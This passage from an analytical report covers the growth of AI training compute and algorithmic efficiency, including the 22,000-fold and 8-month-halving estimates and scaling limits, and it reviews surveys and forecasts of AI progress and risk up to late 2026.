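When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's, so the size of the collection does not explain the disagreement. Their preferred explanation is that in late 2015 a few companies began to build flagship systems with 10 to 100 times the usual training compute, starting with AlphaGo. OpenAI's trend line begins with a network trained on two gaming cards and ends with AlphaGo Zero, which by one rough estimate cost $35 million. Its slope therefore combines ordinary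 growth with a one-time jump in spending. Lyzhov's comparison starts from AlphaGo Zero, at the top of that jump. GPT-3 probably cost about $5 million, so growth appears to stall between the two, even though training compute in the rest of the field kept doubling about twice a year.

This explanation involves some judgement. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large systems by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match. Other thresholds made little difference, but the main estimate for large systems rests on only 16 of them, and the researchers said they were not confident in the distinction. The data also fit a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017, though neither interpretation is consistent with a general stall.

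The evidence for the break around 2010 is much stronger, and the result barely changes if the new era starts in 2012 instead. Growth accelerated in the strict sense that the doubling time itself fell to about a quarter of its earlier length. The ten-year figure is imprecise, because the 95 per cent interval for the 5.7-month doubling time runs from 4.3 to 9.0 months, which corresponds to between 10,000-fold and 250 million-fold growth in a decade. The dataset also leaves out trial runs and most secret commercial systems.

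### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) points out that the cost of running AI systems therefore stayed roughly stable for decades.

After 2012, most of the growth in the computing used to train the largest AI models came from higher spending and the use of more chips at once. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, separated these factors from better hardware in OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth. They used Moore's law to estimate the hardware gain at about sevenfold, which leaves a factor of about 43,000 for spending and the use of more chips. Moore's law is only an approximation, since chips designed for neural networks improved faster than that, but even a 50-fold hardware gain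 would leave a factor of 6,000.

The compute used to train image networks grew because training took more machine-days and each machine became faster. Counting each GPU or TPU as one machine, AlexNet took about 11 machine-days in 2012. In 2017, ResNeXt-101 took more than 80, using eight GPUs for more than ten days. In 2019, Google's NoisyStudent took about 6,000, using about 1,000 TPUs for six days, and each TPU was far faster than the GPUs used for AlexNet.

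Technical limits, as well as money, restricted the size of training runs. According to OpenAI, most researchers before 2014 lacked the software and equipment to train on more than about eight GPUs, and for the next two years, adding chips beyond a hundred or so brought little benefit. Larger batches of examples, faster links between chips and new training procedures then raised that limit, which made it possible for a company to spend millions on a training run.

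Larger budgets have remained the main source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to spending. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, gives figures for the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and a data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Total speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, with roughly a factor of 19 from the number of chips and a factor of 8 from the speed of each. A Blackwell chip also costs much more than an A100, so the 8-fold gain in chip speed overstates how much cheaper computation has become.

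### The same result with less computation

Better methods reduce the amount of computation a task needs. To measure this, Hernandez and Brown took image networks published between 2012 and 2019 and retrained them on ImageNet. They recorded how much computation each had used when it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had the right answer among its five guesses for 79.1 per cent of the pictures.

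AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training pictures, while EfficientNet, from 2019, needed four, each taking half as much computation. Total computation fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. The table shows the networks that held the record over that period. A figure below 1 in the third column means a pass took more computation than AlexNet's.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computation per pass | Total reduction |
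|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet, second version (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

The 44-fold gain depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for every network except AlexNet, and this change often doubled or quadrupled the measured gain. It favours the newer networks, although a better schedule is arguably an improvement in method too. But nobody had designed the newer networks to reach such a modest accuracy quickly, so they might have done better with some tuning. Progress was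 faster in translation, where the 2017 Transformer needed a sixty-first of the computation to match a 2014 system.

If hardware improvements double the number of operations a dollar buys every two years, that number grows 11-fold over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so a task that needs only a forty-fourth as many operations costs 1/484 of what it did.

Hernandez and Brown applied the same reasoning to the largest training runs. By 2018 these runs used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, and methods had become 25 times as efficient, so they estimated that "effective compute" had grown by a factor of 7.5 million. This means that somebody using the methods of 2012 would have needed that many times AlexNet's training compute to match the leading systems of 2018. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. The estimate depends on the efficiency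 gain measured on small image networks being about the same for systems trained with hundreds of thousands of times as much computation, and later work on language models casts doubt on that.

### Halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did not train old models again. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law, in which the error depends on the number of weights, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, and added the passage of time:

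error = *A* / (*N* × *e*^(*at*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × *e*^(*bt*))^*β*

Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve. In the formula, a better method has the same effect as a larger model or more text. If *a* is 0.7, for example, a model trained a year later performs as though it had about twice as many weights, because *e*^0.7 is about 2.

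With their preferred version of the formula, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and got a total saving of about 22,000-fold, a figure that other writers have often repeated. Ho and colleagues were wary of it because they had not observed a saving that large anywhere in their data. The interval is also wide enough to allow a saving of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold over the nine years.

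Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so they concluded that scale had mattered more than method, attributing 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and more data. The share due to better methods also shrank, from about 41 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to about 7 per cent between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

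The effects of newer methods and greater size are hard to separate because the models with the newest methods were usually also the largest. A statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. Ho and colleagues also could not distinguish better methods from better training text, and their formula does not identify which inventions produced the saving.

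### Taking the 22,000 apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much computation individual changes to small language models saved. Most changes, such as a new activation function, saved less than half of the computation. Together, the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer produced a 7.9-fold gain, far less than the estimate.

Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so their estimates come from other papers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, save a factor of about 2. Better training text saves up to a factor of 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens save about 1.6. Multiplying these by the savings from the tested improvements gives a factor of about 76. The overall estimate of progress is 290 times larger than these known inventions explain.

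Their explanation is that the largest gains appear only at large scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how the error fell as computation increased, after subtracting the part that no model can remove. This error fell as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Reducing it by a tenth took 4.8 times as much computation with an LSTM but only 3.1 times as much with a Transformer. The difference compounds, so after ten such reductions the Transformer's advantage is about 80 times what it was at the start.

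In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high error and 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Projected saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division between model size and text | 3.7 times |
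| Everything else | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

This is still smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but the unexplained gap is far smaller than before. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain because their formula gave it the same advantage at every model size, which averaged large savings with small ones.

The projection is very sensitive to small errors in the slopes, because it extends the curves to more than ten thousand times the computation used in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, and a different way of redrawing the curves gives a range from 17 to over 2 million. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The ranking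 of the changes is more reliable than the total, because the first two rows of the table accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

Text quality is the largest open question. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They cite a 2024 comparison that claimed a tenfold saving for one new dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

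They also found that the rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and discover nothing new, each model is still more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM, and the gain grows by about 63 per cent a year. But every one of them has the same twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. A figure such as "halving every eight months" therefore measures how far the field has moved from its old methods, not whether researchers are still finding better ones.

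### Three inputs that depend on one another

Computation, data and methods can be treated as separate inputs, and their contributions multiplied, if a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. The proportion that the Transformer saves varies with scale. A method might, for example, be worth a factor of 10 on a small computer and a factor of 20 on one ten times as powerful. The method alone gives a gain of 10, and so does the larger computer alone. Multiplying these gains gives 100, but the method and the larger computer together give 200. The extra factor of two comes from the combination, so any division of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

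For people with small computers, methods have improved much less than the famous figure suggests. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20 times in ten years, less than the 32 times Moore's law would provide. Large companies got most of the benefit and were also in a better position to discover it.

Progress in methods also depends on money. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think it likely that this growth helped methods keep improving at the pace they measured. The amount of data used depends on spending too, since a larger training budget is useful only with more text. So the spending that began around 2012 probably drove all three inputs, and a slowdown would affect methods and data as well as the number of chips.

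### The argument that growth could not last

Thompson and colleagues thought this dependence on computation would soon halt progress. They argued that, in theory, a network's error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. The network must grow along with the data, so it also needs four times as many weights, and training it takes at least 16 times as much compute.

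They then examined 1,058 papers to see what had happened in practice. For ImageNet, computation rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 512 (2⁹) times as much computation. The 95 per cent interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth, and computation explained only 43 per cent of the differences between networks. For some other tasks the apparent power was around 50, which probably means that computation had little to do with the improvement.

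Thompson and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent would cost about $100 billion. Another curve that fitted the data about equally well gave $10¹⁹, far more than all the money in the world. They gave both figures to show how much more efficient deep learning had to become, and did not expect anyone to pay either sum.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) instead extended OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. At the rental price of Google's TPUs, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train. A system on the trend line would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than the economic output of the United States by June 2026. Falling computation prices would barely delay this, because 3.4 months of growth in compute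 would offset each halving of the price. If the price halved every four years, the cost would pass US output in November 2026, and if it halved every two years, in May 2027.

They also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if they had underestimated the chip supply tenfold, that point would come only a year later. A third difficulty was communication between chips. One 2021 model was so large that each copy took up 280 GPUs, which had to exchange results constantly.

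Lohn and Musser concluded that the very steep growth trend in computation would break within two or three years and that progress would then rely more on better algorithms and on models built for particular uses. Their arithmetic was sound, but a break in that trend did not mean computation would stop being the main source of progress, since its growth could slow a great deal and still be very fast.

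### What happened by 2026

That is roughly what happened. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. It lists the largest known training run as that of Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of what the 3.4-month trend would have predicted, but about 1,600 times what GPT-3 used five years earlier. The increase since GPT-3 amounts to a doubling every 5.8 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found for ordinary systems. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the current doubling time at 5.2 months.

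Budgets grew far beyond what seemed likely in 2022. Lohn and Musser had described $2 billion as a very high price but within the means of a nation state. Three and a half years later, a private company trained Grok 4, which would have cost about $2.6 billion at the TPU price they used, though newer chips made it cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that total spending on computation, which includes running models for customers, was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

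Some of this growth has limits. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates that the longest could last a year by around 2029. Developers are unlikely to train a model for much longer than that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want to see a return on one project before they pay for the next.

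Chips are the other limit. The supply of new computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with about five for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI chips probably do other work, so the leading developers can take a larger share of them and the gap can persist for some time. But a share that doubles every year goes from 1 per cent to 100 per cent in less than seven years. After that, training compute could grow no faster than the supply of chips. If that supply kept growing at its current rate, training compute would still rise nearly 10,000-fold in a decade, compared with about 50-fold per decade before 2010.

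## Surveys of researchers and the public

Amodei and Hernandez, who both worked at one company, cited the growth of training compute as a reason to start work on safety immediately. Surveys show what larger groups of researchers believed, and a few included direct questions about how much hardware, data and methods had contributed to progress. The answers depend heavily on who replied and how the question was worded.

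### Polls before deep learning

Some researchers feared intelligent machines long before neural networks worked well. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. When asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, roughly half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

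Michie also asked how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 1 per cent said ten years, 17 per cent said 20 years, 19 per cent said 50 years and 25 per cent said more than 50. These figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 40 per cent of respondents expected it to take more than 50 years.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The participants included the workshop's surviving members and graduate students funded by the US military's research agency. They voted electronically on the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 (41 per cent) were for "never", 50 were for more than 50 years away, and only nine were for within the next 25 years.

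The wording probably raised the number of "never" votes. Someone who thinks a machine will never feel grief could vote "never" and still expect machines to do all paid work. Only 14 per cent voted "never" on the narrower question of when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

People with a special interest in general AI gave much earlier dates in smaller polls. In 2009, a group of 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2040. At another conference in 2011, the median estimate among 35 participants was that human-level AI had even odds of arriving by 2050.

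### Four groups of experts, 2012 to 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, wanted a larger and more varied sample. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could match or outdo a typical person in most occupations. They also asked how good or bad HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be.

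| Group | Replies | Median year for even odds of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
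| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The combined figures give too much weight to the people most interested in the subject. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences made up 20 per cent of those invited but 42 per cent of those who replied, and they were also the most worried. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations would lower the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 18 to about 12 per cent. This adjustment still assumes that the people in each group who did not reply agreed with those who did.

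Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. The first questionnaires went out in November 2012, weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
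| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 33% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

Neural networks, hardware and data each had the support of more than a third of respondents, but none had a majority, and all three ranked below the study of human thinking. Müller and Bostrom called the list of options eclectic, so small differences in rank mean little. The responses still show that many experts had not yet concluded that AI would come from large networks trained on large amounts of data.

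### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. He polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour reserved for distinguished researchers, and 80 replied. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. According to the article's headline, the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

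Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine that the poll had asked only for a date, not about threats, and that a danger more than 25 years away may still take a long time to prepare for.

Etzioni's critics were right about the headline. His poll is also consistent with the earlier dates. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2050, and only a 50 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years after that. Most of them would presumably also have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni and his critics disagreed mainly about whether such a date was a reason to relax.

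### Did researchers think progress was speeding up?

The longest-running series of surveys began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

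Sixty-seven per cent of the researchers surveyed said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first half. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016.

This result is the most direct evidence that specialists felt AI was accelerating in the years after AlexNet. But steady exponential growth also produces larger gains in the second half of any period, and people remember recent work better, so a majority would probably say the same in any fast-growing field. Later answers fit this explanation. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of respondents in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023 said progress had been faster in the second half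 of their time in the field.

### What researchers credited

The same surveys asked researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with less of each input. For most inputs, they had to imagine half as much. For hardware, the 2016 question gave the fall in the cost of computing over ten years as 20-fold and asked them to imagine a 5-fold fall instead. This also removes nearly half of the improvement, since a 20-fold fall is about 4.3 halvings of the cost and a 5-fold fall is about 2.3.

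AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives median answers, each based on answers from 59 to 71 people. AI Impacts repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent.

| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
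| Half as much work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much effort by researchers | 30% | 25% |

Researchers believed that hardware, algorithms and data had all mattered greatly. They rated hardware and data more highly in 2022, after several years in which the most impressive systems had also been the largest. They thought halving the number of researchers would have slowed progress the least, even though researchers produce the algorithms. Perhaps they expected the remaining half would still have found most of the important ideas.

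The answers for hardware, algorithms and data add up to 140 per cent in 2016 and 160 per cent in 2022. If each input contributed separately to progress, halving all three could remove only about half of it. The answers make sense if the inputs depend on one another, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer and training compute. But few respondents could have checked their answers for consistency, since each saw only three of the five questions, chosen at random.

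The examples in the questions may have influenced respondents too. The hardware question gave 75 and 20 per cent as example answers, while the questions about data, funding and algorithms gave only 20 per cent. This could have raised the estimates for hardware, but it cannot explain why the estimates for algorithms were equally high in 2016.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the question again in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Hardware still came first, but algorithms had dropped to the bottom alongside researchers' effort. Unusually many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. They concluded that the fairly even spread of answers counts against the popular view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. No input was far ahead of the rest in the two earlier surveys either.

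### How the wording changes a forecast

The surveys asked about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist after fixed numbers of years. In 2016 the first group's median for a 50 per cent chance was 40 years, but the second group's median probability after 40 years was 30 per cent. In 2023 the answers to the two versions placed a 50 per cent chance 17 and 34 years away.

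The surveys combined the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and averaging the curves. If one researcher gives HLMI an 80 per cent chance by 2050 and another gives it 20 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and 2050 becomes the forecast although neither researcher thought the chance was 50 per cent.

A larger discrepancy appeared when some respondents were asked to forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the combined forecasts were 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The median probability within twenty years was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations.

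The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. Nobody knows which version of the question produced the more accurate forecast, so a newspaper could truthfully report either about 2060 or about 2140 as the date by which researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to surpass people.

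### Who did not reply

About four-fifths of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not answer, and in principle their answers could have reversed any result. Of those who did answer, 67 per cent thought that progress was speeding up. The share among everyone contacted would have been 14 per cent if none of the others thought so, and 93 per cent if all of them did.

Grace and colleagues looked up 399 of the people who had not replied. These nonrespondents had been in the field longer than the respondents (11.1 years against 8.6), and their work had been cited more often (about 4,500 times on average against 2,700). Neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's date for HLMI, so these differences probably did not distort the forecast much. Where respondents had studied mattered far more, as those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with first degrees from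 North America expected it in 74. But each region's share was similar among respondents and nonrespondents.

These checks cannot detect differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents that are unrelated to age, fame or region. Worried people may, for example, be more willing to answer a survey about AI. To reduce that risk, the organisers kept the subject out of their invitations and paid people to take part. In 2023 they contacted 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 and received 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people preoccupied with the dangers did not dominate the sample.

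### Concern rose before the dates moved

Three surveys with nearly identical questions show how opinion changed. Russell's problem, in the last row of the table, is that an AI system pursuing a badly specified goal may give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with even odds of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with even odds of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
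| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely badly, for example in human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Call Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date for HLMI moved by one year, even though AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all came out in that period. The date moved much more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and a more capable model, GPT-4, but support for safety research hardly changed. If technical advances had worried researchers by bringing human-level AI closer, the expected date should have moved before the concern or along with it.

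Advances could still have contributed by making the problem look urgent even to people who did not expect human-level AI any sooner. Researchers also heard much more about safety in those years, and none of these surveys asked people why they held their views. Respondents disagreed widely despite the stable 5 per cent figure. In 2022, 48 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while a quarter gave it no chance.

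A 2019 survey is only loosely comparable with the others in this series, because it used a different definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and reworded many questions. The framing effects show how much such changes can matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported that the researchers surveyed expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, and that their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent.

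### Scoring the forecasts from 2016

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, and at least 24 people answered for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. Researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, so the dates for many of these forecasts have now arrived. The table gives the year in which they expected the chance of each task being feasible to reach 50%.

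| Task | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Programs were still far below human level in 2019 | Too optimistic |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | In 2019 a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Robots shown in 2024 were still much slower | Too optimistic |
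| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Large language models could do this for most major languages by about 2023 | About right |
| Write simple Python programs from examples | 2024 | Language models could do this by about 2021 | 3 years late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | A program passed the human score on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 | 5 years late |
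| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 | 3 years late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A language model passed the top human score on a past paper in 2025 | 25 years late |
| Prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals | 2059 | AI was solving important open problems in large numbers by 2026 | Over 30 years late |

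"Late" here means that the forecast date was later than the event. Some verdicts are debatable because few developers test their systems on exactly these tasks. A laboratory may also have been able to do a task years before anyone tried it, which would make the researchers' forecasts look better than they were. The theorem task required a program to think up and prove theorems routinely and on its own, and it is hard to say when AI fully met this requirement.

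Researchers' forecasts for games and language were accurate to within a few years, but they were too optimistic about some real or simulated physical tasks. Their largest error by far was in mathematics. They expected AI to succeed in the Putnam contest about 24 years after it could write essays, but the two came within about three years of each other.

A single event cannot refute a probabilistic forecast. Respondents asked for the probability that AI would match the best Putnam students within ten years put it at 5 per cent, and events with a 5 per cent chance do happen. But respondents to later surveys made the same error. In 2023 researchers estimated that AI would take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

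A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this forecast with what happened. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. A likely reason for the speed is that developers could train models on computer-checked proofs.

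For 15 of the 18 tasks compared across the years, researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 predicted later dates for AI to perform them than researchers had in 2016. The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that experts steadily brought their forecasts forward as AI improved.

### Todd's review of recent forecasts

Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026 and finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

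| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

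Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He attributes his errors mainly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. If capabilities grow faster than expected, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue will all tend to be too low, so the four misses are not independent and are weaker evidence of general bias than they look. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

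Other forecasters did well when predicting a single year of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in a survey with results at the end of 2025. The forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. They were fairly close on software engineering. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their prediction was 20 points too low.

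The FrontierMath result is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters generally failed to foresee progress. Forecasters in this survey expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than most people on Todd's panel expected by the end of 2026. The choice of forecasters seems to have affected the predictions at least as much as the difficulty of the question did.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI transforming the world within a few years, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Scoring such a forecast also requires judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress on the length of coding tasks at either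 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace, because the graph first published with the scenario contained an error.

### What the public thought

Pollsters in the 2010s mostly asked the public whether AI was good or bad, so their polls provide little evidence of what people thought about its pace. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey of about 28,000 people in the European Union, 61 per cent had a positive view of robots and AI, but 88 per cent agreed that these technologies needed careful management. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They found that 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it, while 82 per cent wanted careful management.

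Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were more worried about high-level machine intelligence than about AI in general. Thirty-four per cent expected it to be harmful, including 12 per cent who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, while 26 per cent expected it to be beneficial. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, decades before the researchers' date. The survey defined it as machines outperforming a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, which is easier than outperforming everyone at every task, but this definition can hardly explain the whole difference.

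Polls that repeated the same question are the best evidence of change. Monmouth University found that 44 per cent of Americans in 2015, and 55 per cent in January 2023, were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. Most of the recorded increase therefore came after 2020, around the time that the public could try ChatGPT, but many Americans were already worried in 2015.

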